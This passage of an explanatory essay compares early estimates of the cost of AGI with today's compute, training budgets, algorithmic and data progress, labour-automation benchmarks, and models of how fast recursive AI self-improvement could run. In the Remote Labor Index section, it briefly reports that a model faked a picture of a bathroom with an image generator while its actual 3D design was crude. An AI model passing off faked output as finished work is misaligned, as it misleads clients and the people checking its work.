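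Mahoney then compared the price with wages. A worker cost about $10,000 a year on average worldwide, and an AGI would have to cost less. Assuming the price of computing halved every 18 months to two years, he thought this was at least 10 to 15 years away, or 30 without shortcuts. The two estimates are consistent, since the extra factor of a thousand takes ten halvings, or another 15 to 20 years.

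Porter's $33,000 computer had almost exactly the 10¹² bits of memory that Mahoney wanted. But it could look up only about 160 million random locations a second, so speed would be the problem.

### Richfield's objections

Steve Richfield, who was designing a new type of processor, disputed nearly every number. He had heard from laboratory researchers that only about one synapse in 200 has any measurable effect, but they wouldn't publish the figure because they couldn't prove it. He also thought one bit per synapse was too little, since synapses seem to do precise analogue computation and a simulation must also record which neurons they connect.

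These objections largely cancel out. If one synapse in 200 works, there are 5 × 10¹² working synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so recording where each working synapse leads would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is about a fifth of Mahoney's figure, not counting the strength of the connections.

Richfield also wrongly said that 90% of the 10¹¹ neurons were really glial cells, which support neurons and work much more slowly. Later counts found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain and a similar number of glial cells.

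He said Thomas Landauer's figure was not comparable, because the brain needs room to work out what to remember as well as room for the finished memories. The objection is a good one and also applies to Turing, whose 10⁹ digits left little room for this work.

Mahoney had suggested that the brain also needs large numbers of neurons to control movement accurately. Richfield thought movements are a series of corrections instead, and had tested the idea on a roof with the neurophysiologist William Calvin. The two took turns throwing pea gravel at a target while the other blocked the thrower's arm at various points. They lost surprisingly little accuracy, although the interruptions should have ruined their throws if accuracy depended on using a great many neurons to plan the whole throw in advance. The experiment was informal, but if Richfield was right, a machine could control its movements with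 less computing than Mahoney assumed.

Early AGI researchers disagreed most about when AGI would arrive. Richfield thought that Moore's law had broken down because transistors had become too small, but that a better arrangement of the same parts could make chips 10,000 times faster. He said that with enough funding, such a chip could bring AGI to market in a couple of years for about the price of a PC.

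Hall (2008) had already answered the claim about the chip. Hall had led a ten-year project to develop that kind of processor, in which thousands of simple units all carry out the same instruction. He told Richfield that the bottleneck in existing computers was moving data to and from memory, and that sending each instruction across the whole chip would take so long that the gain would be about a hundredfold instead of 10,000-fold. He also said that nobody knew how to program such machines. He had stopped designing them and returned to AI because he expected Moore's law to provide the computing power before anybody could write the software.

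In September, Richfield proposed spreading about a billion dollars across every approach to AGI to see where the easy gains were. Mahoney replied that researchers had already made the easy gains by the early 1960s, citing earlier work on neural networks, translation programs and speech recognition. Google and Microsoft had billions to spend and strong reasons to spend them on AI, so perhaps the problem was hard.

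### Ten lines a day and 150 words a minute

In July 2011 Mahoney described his own plan, which was to have the whole internet build AGI. People and specialised programs would exchange messages in ordinary language, and the system would pass each message to whichever person or program could best deal with it. He thought writing the software would take a tiny effort compared with providing the computers and the human knowledge. He compared the project to the Web, whose first protocols had taken one person six weeks. He didn't mind whether Goertzel's software or somebody else's answered the messages, and left that to the market.

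Mahoney (2019) returned to the subject in *The future of AGI* in February 2019, when Goertzel's OpenCog project, the successor to Novamente, was about to miss its target of human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. He wrote that OpenCog's learning programs had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems and that the project had never built a knowledge base. Meanwhile, large companies had made speech recognition and translation work.

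He argued that even if Moore's law could continue, it would improve only hardware, and AGI also needs software and knowledge. Programmers had written about ten lines a day ever since 1950, by his estimate, so better hardware had not made them faster. Nor would it speed up the supply of knowledge, because people can communicate only about 150 words a minute.

Mahoney's claim about software seems to contradict Kurzweil's. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years, programmers would have become about 2,900 times more productive between 1950 and 2019. The claims can both be right if they measure different things, because a programmer may still write ten lines a day while each line does far more by calling code that other people have written.

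Mahoney estimated how much software a mind might need by treating the six billion bits in a person's DNA as 300 million lines of code, at 20 bits a line. Writing that much code at ten lines a day, 250 days a year, would take 120,000 person-years and cost about $16 billion at the salaries in Goertzel's budget.

A software estimate based on all human DNA is probably much too high, because most of that DNA has nothing to do with intelligence. In 2008 Mahoney had estimated that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information are enough to produce a brain. That is equivalent to 500,000 lines of code, or 200 person-years of work, which would cost $26 million. Goertzel's budget of 165 person-years and $25 million is similar only by coincidence, but by Mahoney's 2008 estimate a small team could afford to write the software.

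A program's length also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. Mahoney estimated that evolution needed about 10⁵⁰ operations on DNA to produce ours. Lloyd generously estimated that all man-made computers up to 2001 had performed about 10³¹ operations. Turing would have answered that an experimenter doesn't have to search at random.

Knowledge is expensive because people convey it slowly. Suppose a machine had to learn what one person knows by listening, and that the person knows 10⁹ bits, Thomas Landauer's estimate. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so speech at 150 words a minute conveys about 900 bits a minute. The person would have to talk for some 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. A machine that replaced the world's workers would need what billions of people know. If just 1% of each person's knowledge were unique, seven billion people would have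 to talk for 185 hours each. At the average wage Mahoney uses, about $5 an hour, this would cost about $6.5 trillion, hundreds of times his highest figure for software.

Goertzel replied that the limit on knowledge "obviously makes no sense". He argued that face recognition programs had learned from huge collections of photographs all at once, and that machines would learn by reading the Web once they could understand language well enough. He accused Mahoney of underestimating the speedup possible from better algorithms.

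Knowledge can still be expensive under his answer, but people have already done much of the work by writing down what they know for other reasons. A person listening day and night at 150 words a minute would need almost 13,000 years to get through a trillion words, while a machine can read as fast as its hardware allows. Mahoney's limit still applies to whatever nobody has written down, such as how a particular office really works.

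Mahoney set the threshold for self-improvement at a whole civilisation rather than one person. Goertzel thought this was only an upper bound, since engineers could design a system specifically for self-improvement and might need far fewer resources.

Goertzel admitted that OpenCog had attracted less money and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he still believed in its design. He pointed out that the inventors of neural networks had been similarly disappointed in the 1960s and 1970s, and that neural networks succeeded once money and suitable hardware were available. The comparison supports Moravec's case at least as much as Goertzel's, because the inventors had their basic design decades before computers were fast enough to show what it could do.

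## Which of the early cost estimates held up

Most of the dates that early AGI researchers gave have now passed. Their hardware forecasts did better than their forecasts of AGI itself:

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A machine could pass for a person with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage and no faster parts | Even a small current language model takes up about a hundred times that storage, and training one takes vastly faster machines |
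| Moravec, 1976 | Hardware to match the brain for $1 million by 1986 | Supercomputers reached the speed he had in mind in the late 1990s, for tens of millions of dollars |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | About right for speed, far off for memory |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A personal computer matches the brain by about 2020, human-level AI in 2029 | $1,000 buys about a hundredth of his figure for the brain; the second date is still to come |
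| Voss, 2006 | AGI in less than ten years | No AGI by 2016 |
| Goertzel, 2010 | An "AGI toddler" for $25 million in five years | He never got the money |
| OpenCog, 2011 | Human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021 | Missed |
| Mahoney, 2008 | AGI cheaper than a $10,000-a-year worker, in 10 to 15 years at the earliest | The computer he specified now costs less than that, but no system can do the whole range of paid work |
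| Mahoney, 2019 | People can pass on knowledge to machines at only 150 words a minute | Wrong for anything already in writing |

### Running a model and training it

The early estimates of the brain's computing power were rates, in operations per second, so they apply to running a mind. A current AI model also needs computing to learn before it can run. During training, the model processes text in tokens (words or parts of words) while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas every new person must learn from scratch. The computing for training is therefore a one-time total, while the computing for running is a continuing rate that rises with the number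 of copies.

The computing rate needed to run an AI model is probably close to the early estimates. Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, but one that used a trillion parameters for each token and wrote 50 tokens a second would need 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and sold for about $30,000 in 2023, which works out to 3.3 × 10¹³ for every $1,000. Performance per dollar has since grown by about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so $1,000 buys roughly 10¹⁴ in 2026. At the same growth rate, it would not buy Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ until the late 2030s.

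Moravec's memory estimate of 100 terabytes was much too high for this kind of machine. That much data would fill 1,250 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Mahoney's shortcut, with 10¹² bits of memory, was closer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion parameters, which take up roughly 10¹¹ bits when compressed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that, with the same amount of training computation, this model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020.

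Training an AI model takes far more computing than the brain's speed would suggest. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 160,000 years to do the same training. In *The future of AGI*, Mahoney estimated that a brain performs 10²⁵ operations in a lifetime, so the run used about as many operations as 50 lifetimes. A lifetime may be the wrong comparison, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took billions of years to produce.

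Cheaper hardware made such runs possible. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the amount behind a current Claude Opus model, on machines from different periods. On ENIAC, a 1946 American computer, they would have cost $9 × 10²¹ in today's money, tens of millions of times the world's annual output. They would have cost $12 billion on the Titan supercomputer in 2012, and they cost $105 million on rented H100s in 2026. By these figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 720 billion between 1946 and 2012 (the post's "719 trillion" is a slip) and by a further factor of 114 by 2026.

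Moravec seems to have been right that AI lacked computing power, since many of the ideas behind modern AI are decades old, but he greatly underestimated how much more it needed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the statistical prediction of English text in 1948. Frank Rosenblatt invented a simple artificial neuron in 1957 and discussed networks with many layers by 1962.

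### What companies spend and what small teams asked for

Goertzel's five-year budget of $25 million would have paid for less than a quarter of that $105 million training run, and the final run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, $25 million would last less than five hours. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and training. In 2024, most of its computing for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

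Capital spending by the largest technology companies is higher still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and figures that Fortune reported in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. That $740 billion would pay for Goertzel's project almost 30,000 times, and the billion dollars Richfield wanted to spread across every approach to AGI equals about twelve hours of spending at that rate. Much of the money buys machines to serve customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, so the total isn't the price of inventing AGI.

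Moravec, Kurzweil and Mahoney all based the dates in their forecasts on the falling price of computing, but in recent years rising budgets have contributed more to the growth in training computation. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the most expensive training run it covers, for Google's Minerva, cost $3.3 million. At MIT FutureTech's rates, Grok 4's run would cost about $525 million.

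No small team reached its target. OpenCog's 2011 timeline projected that the system would pass through a series of developmental stages and reach "full-on human level AGI" by 2019–2021. By Mahoney's account, in 2019 its vision program could recognise handwritten digits and another component could evolve short programs to fit examples, but its language program relied on rules, broke easily and couldn't learn well from ordinary text. He also said that the database meant to connect the components scaled poorly across several computers, and that the team never integrated it. Goertzel replied that some of the work was continuing at SingularityNET, another of his projects.

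OpenCog's failure shows that its schedule was wrong, but it is weaker evidence about the design, which never ran on powerful hardware. It also doesn't show that design is unimportant, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability. Over time, frontier developers increased their computing nearly 5,000-fold, while the algorithms they all shared made that computing only 7.5 times more effective. A better design could let a small team do much more with its money, but not thousands of times more.

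### How much came from better algorithms

Kurzweil and Mahoney, thinking of programmers' output, both expected software to improve much more slowly than hardware. Researchers now usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing a program needs to reach the same result. By that measure, software has often improved as fast as hardware or faster.

Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). MIT FutureTech's cost figures for 1946 and 2026 imply almost exactly the same rate over 80 years. No comparable figure exists for language-model algorithms since the 1950s, because no program then could do today's tasks.

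Some older fields have longer records of algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. For the two games, Grace took published estimates of how much a doubling of hardware improves play and credited the rest to software. Across the fields, gains from algorithms were about 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace considered this estimate optimistic because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

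*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes another test, in which researchers ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better machines.

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from 231 language models and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over the same period, the computing used in training rose by about seven orders of magnitude. Hardware became cheaper, with computing per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year, which explains about two of those seven orders. Bigger budgets and longer runs explain the other five. Better algorithms added another 4.3 orders, more than twice as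 much as cheaper hardware.

These figures are very uncertain. Researchers often don't know how much computing went into a model, and tests stop being useful once models score close to 100%. The published error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

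*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where the 22,000-fold gain came from. It reports experiments on small models, each trained with one innovation removed. Most innovations saved less than half of the computing, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold in the smallest comparison to an estimated 77-fold at 2017 computing levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels.

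By their estimate, algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the gain would disappear without large amounts of computation. At 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in a decade, while Moore's law gave a 32-fold improvement over the same period.

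The experiments were small, and the results for 2023 rely on extending trend lines across several orders of magnitude. If those results are right, Goertzel was correct that Mahoney underrated algorithms, but the best algorithms needed expensive hardware that Goertzel had not budgeted for. Researchers with little computing power might also have overlooked the Transformer, since its advantage was modest at the scale they could afford.

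Mahoney's estimate of ten lines of code a day no longer holds at the leading companies. METR (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that its model Mythos enabled staff to merge eight times as much code, but warns that more code doesn't mean proportionately more research.

### Knowledge without typing

Part of what researchers count as progress in algorithms is progress in data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the newest text made training 12 times more efficient, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The newer text helped mostly because its collectors had learned to filter out unhelpful material, and less because it contained new facts. The result may not hold for large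 models, because poor text harms them less and many design improvements were valuable mainly for letting larger models train without breaking down.

This supports Mahoney's view that knowledge is a major input, but not his estimate of its cost. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, which already contains the right answer, so nobody has to explain or label anything. The 2019 collection in the podcast's experiment had about nine billion tokens, and frontier models may learn from hundreds of trillions. At Mahoney's 150 words a minute, speaking one hundred trillion tokens would take almost a million years.

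Goertzel was right that machines would learn by reading the Web. He expected researchers to solve language understanding first, but language models learned to understand language by reading.

Developers still have to pay for some knowledge. Existing text is finite, and the gains from filtering it better will eventually run out. Developers also train models on text written by other models, but the podcast's experiment didn't test how far this can replace new human text. Companies now pay experts to produce examples and build practice tasks for skills that people rarely write down. According to Ho's newsletter post, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Mahoney's bottleneck therefore remains for unwritten knowledge, but the cost so far is hundreds or thousands of times lower than the $6.5 trillion his assumptions imply.

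People disagree about how serious the remaining data shortage is. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* judged that developers could probably overcome data limits until 2030. One worry is that a model might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this objection and concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

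### Mahoney's wage test

The hardware that Mahoney specified in 2008 now costs less than the $10,000 a year he assumed for an average worker. Two H100 GPUs have more than the 10¹² bits of memory he called for and about 200 times the speed. Renting both for a 2,000-hour working year at $1.50 an hour each costs $6,000. Copying a brain without shortcuts would still cost more than the worker, because the 10¹⁵ bits of memory he estimated for it would fill more than 1,500 H100s.

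Whether the finished work is cheaper depends on the task. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on real freelance jobs, contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI reports that freelancers originally earned $143,991 for these projects, or about $600 each. When the test came out, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the freelancers' earnings, so the agent succeeded mainly on lower-paid jobs.

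The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the best result to 15.8% in less than a year. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, a quarter of the average human price. But at $150 per attempt, a client who kept only the acceptable results would pay about $950 for each one. This is an upper limit on the cost of the attempts, since many used less than the full budget, but it leaves out the cost of checking the work. Checking is hard to automate. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of another model's work, while human judges accepted only about 6%. In one case, that model had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D design was crude.

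How long a job takes a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

METR directly compared the costs of using AI agents and people to improve software. For a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated, partly from interviews with two contributors, that each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents gave better value than people for at most the first $3,000 or so of spending, and people gave better value after that. Some older models made no real progress however much was spent. METR tested models from before July 2026, with software that it considered inefficient.

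Newer models still fall short on longer work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, including the two that lead its index of AI ability, and none met its standard for employees. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports on a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, in which every leading agent scored zero on the hardest tier. Even a high score on such tests wouldn't settle Mahoney's question, because the tasks are more self-contained than a real job (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*).

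Once a model can do a task, however, the price of using it falls much faster than Mahoney assumed. He expected the cost of computing to halve every 18 months to two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. If freelance work followed the same trend, the $950 above would drop to $190 or less within a year. For more and more tasks, the obstacle is AI's unreliability rather than its cost.

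### What current systems leave undecided

Nobody built today's AI the way any of these people proposed. It comes closest to Moravec's advice to try crude methods with far more computing, but he also expected programs modelled on the retina and the rest of the nervous system. Like Turing's child machine, it learns instead of relying on hand-written knowledge, though it is trained on more text than any child could read. The internet supplied that text, but it never became the network of cooperating specialists that Mahoney proposed.

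A language model that runs on 10¹⁴ operations a second can't confirm Moravec's estimate of the brain, because the brain might do more computation than that, or much less, and still produce the same behaviour. Hanson's guess that brain emulation would come before human-level AI looks much less likely than it did in 2007, since AI has come so far without emulation. But no one has emulated a human brain, so the cost of doing so is still unknown.

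A much cheaper design may also exist, as Goertzel and Voss believed. By Mahoney's estimate, a person takes in about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, and a hundred trillion tokens is roughly 400,000 times as much. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and suggests that developers have mostly given them more and better data. But people also learn from their senses, and Mahoney put the brain's total lifetime input at 10¹⁹ bits, about 3,000 times as much as those hundred trillion tokens contain. If most of that input helps people learn, they may not be such efficient learners, and a cleverer design would have a smaller gap to close.

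## What would stop the growth first, and how far it could run

A person learns with far less computation than a large AI model does, which suggests that software could become much more efficient. Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought used that difference to estimate how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. After including gains from better chips and more of them, they estimated room for up to 33 orders of magnitude of improvement. Critics like Thorstad can accept that figure and still expect a shortage of computing power, electricity or good ideas to stop the growth much nearer to today's level.

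### The room left in software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues used effective compute to measure the room for growth. By this measure, halving the operations a program needs to get the same result is equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

The software estimate starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain is estimated to use to learn over a lifetime. The corresponding guess for GPT-6 is 10²⁹ FLOP, which assumes that its training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. If an operation is equally useful in both, the model learns five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. The brain's efficiency is probably not the limit. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they learn from could be better. Brains are also constrained by biology, exchange ideas through language, and have a design that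 evolution found by blind search. Improving on the brain is estimated to add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude to the first five, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

The guess of 10²⁹ looks too high for today's models. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses only two orders of magnitude more than a person. If it were also as capable as a top human researcher, the estimate for software would fall from 13 orders of magnitude to 10. Nobody has a measurement to check the other 4 to 12 against. The proven lower bound on matrix multiplication hardly affects them, because it limits only one way of saving operations.

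The team found that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude with today's kind of transistor, and by six in total before reaching the Landauer limit.

Chip production depends on energy. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases multiply to a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

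| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Running total | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 | About three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | 6 | 19 | Many months to refit factories and make the chips |
| Chip production, with solar power on Earth | 5 | 24 | Years to build factories |
| Chip production, with the Sun's whole output | 9 | 33 | Not estimated |

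The delays come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which also converts the totals into jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If the recent relationship between effective compute and ability continues, software would provide about four such jumps and chip technology about two. Chip production would add about two more with solar power on Earth, or five with the Sun's whole output. The total would be about 8 jumps over 24 orders of magnitude in the first case, and about 11 over 33 in the second.

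Only the hardware part of these totals can be compared with Lloyd's limits, because better software gets more out of each operation without adding any. By the team's conversion, the Sun's whole output would power about 10⁴⁶ FLOP a second at the Landauer limit. Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter turned into radiation is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, thousands of times more even if each FLOP takes ten operations. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter can do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, so at ten operations per FLOP, some 12,000 tonnes of it could match the solar-powered system. Machines would run out of energy for erasing bits long before they reached the limit on speed, unless they computed reversibly.

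### The returns to research

How quickly AI could cover that distance depends on how fast improvements get harder to find, which researchers summarise in a number called r. For software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose that machines do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

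2^(1/r) / 2

Each doubling provides twice as many researchers for the next. At r = 1, the next doubling needs twice the research, so it takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. At r = 2, it needs only 1.41 times the research and takes 0.71 times as long, so growth accelerates. At r = 0.5, it needs four times the research and takes twice as long, so growth slows.

With S for efficiency and k for a constant, the same model is

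dS/dt = kS^(2 − 1/r)

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* shows that growth of this form reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent is above 1, which here means that r is above 1. In practice a ceiling would stop it first. The table below shows how long software would take to improve a thousandfold and to use up all 13 orders of magnitude, if the first doubling took three months:

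| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Thousandfold gain | Gain of 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 4,500 years | Longer than the age of the universe |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years | 2,300 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months | 8 months |

Researchers consider all of these values possible. According to Forethought, Epoch AI's estimates for several fields of software run from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and a colleague, after adjusting for kinds of progress that efficiency doesn't capture, estimated 1.2 for AI, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50%. The chance rises to 75% if machines also design the chips, and to 90% if they build them too. All three figures exclude the effects of regulation and conflict.

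The last row of the table can't be quite right, because its later doublings would take less time than training a new model. Forethought puts the fastest conceivable pace at about one doubling a day, a hundred times the recent rate. Even at that speed, growth of 13 orders of magnitude would take at least 43 days.

A more serious weakness is that researchers measured r while computers were getting faster and budgets were growing. In a pure software explosion, millions of machine researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. If researchers and computing start out equally important and the elasticity is 2, a hundred times as many researchers on the same computers would make progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rate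 of progress would not quite double, however many researchers were added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results implied that researchers can replace computing in one version of the model, but not in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Data on four companies over ten years are not enough to show which version is right.

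Past software gains may also be a poor guide to what clever research alone could achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so part of the gain credited to software depended on better hardware. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment, better text accounts for about two-thirds of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. If that holds for large models, estimates of r partly reflect what companies spent on collecting and filtering text. Machine researchers could probably help with this work too, but they might run out of good text to filter.

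### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. One of his examples is economists' finding that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This seems to contradict Forethought's estimate that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar.

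Both figures can fit the same history. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times, or roughly 5 times for each doubling of research. Each doubling of density needed about 15% more research than the last, so ideas were getting harder to find. Human researchers don't double in number when chips improve, but researchers that ran on the chips would, and that would easily keep up with a 15% increase.

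Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. For software, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling needs 78% more research than the last, which is much closer to the 100% at which growth stops accelerating. Forethought also expects its figure for hardware to fall when it counts only the thinking, not laboratories and equipment.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a process has several necessary parts, the part that is hardest to speed up eventually limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose people have to do a fifth of the work in AI research and machines do the rest instantly. Research then goes five times as fast, and better machines can't speed it up further unless they take over some of the remaining fifth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the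 same risk in its own work, because tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time. It also names computing as a possible constraint.

Thorstad also doubts that large gains in computing bring equally large gains in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing has improved results at a roughly steady rate. Forethought makes a similar allowance in its figure of 8 to 11 further jumps, but that many would still be an enormous change.

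### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines feedback, difficulty and delay in one model. It uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a better AI could raise the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. An improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development if R is above 1, while the effect shrinks from round to round if R is below 1.

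In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2, so R is 0.75. As AI improves, more of its work survives the process, and R climbs to about 1.06. Then the remaining improvements get so hard that R falls back below 1 before AI reaches human level. Even this weak and temporary feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence from 72 years to 12. With a at 15, the same step takes less than half a year, though the ceiling on ability is the same in every case.

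Delays limit the speed of growth no matter how much research the machines do. If a new generation takes six months and R is 2, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months. In the model, fast progress also isn't proof of feedback, because more money or computing can speed up progress without changing R.

Nobody has measured a or χ. Burtsev chose their values to produce different kinds of outcome, and set the no-feedback pace so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with surveys of experts. The model shows how much the outcome depends on these quantities, but it can't forecast dates.

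### Power and construction

Burtsev expects electricity, cooling, networks and data centres to limit AI well before fundamental limits on computation do. In the paper's example, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much effective compute as AGI, and infrastructure allows growth of about 28% a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. If AI developers have eight times the computing they need when they reach AGI, construction never delays them. If they have only twice what they need, their needs outgrow the supply and they have to wait. If they have three-quarters of what they need, AGI itself is delayed.

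The growth rate in that example is slow by recent standards. Training runs have lately grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than three years. But that pace depends mostly on companies raising their budgets, which they can't keep doing so fast for much longer.

Electricity looks like a similar obstacle. The first hundredfold increase in Forethought's estimate only takes a larger share of the power the world already generates, though a share of 10 to 30% would mean competing with homes and factories. The next 3,000-fold increase requires new power plants. Building them would take 57 years if supply grew by 15% a year, which Nachtrieb and Smith would consider dramatic. It would take 12 years if supply doubled every year because robots built the solar panels and more robots.

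These limits are much closer than Landauer's or Lloyd's, but they constrain hardware. They would stop a software explosion only if better software can't make up for a shortage of chips, so the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure matters here too.

### What the economists could not rule out

In 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. They use several simple models to study how AI might speed up AI research, breaking the feedback into separate links and asking how much a change in one affects the next. If the whole loop is strong enough, the acceleration sustains itself. Burtsev cites Cunningham and colleagues for a threshold that closely matches R = 1.

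According to a note from METR, the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up progress in algorithms. The other links may be easier to estimate, but r describes this one.

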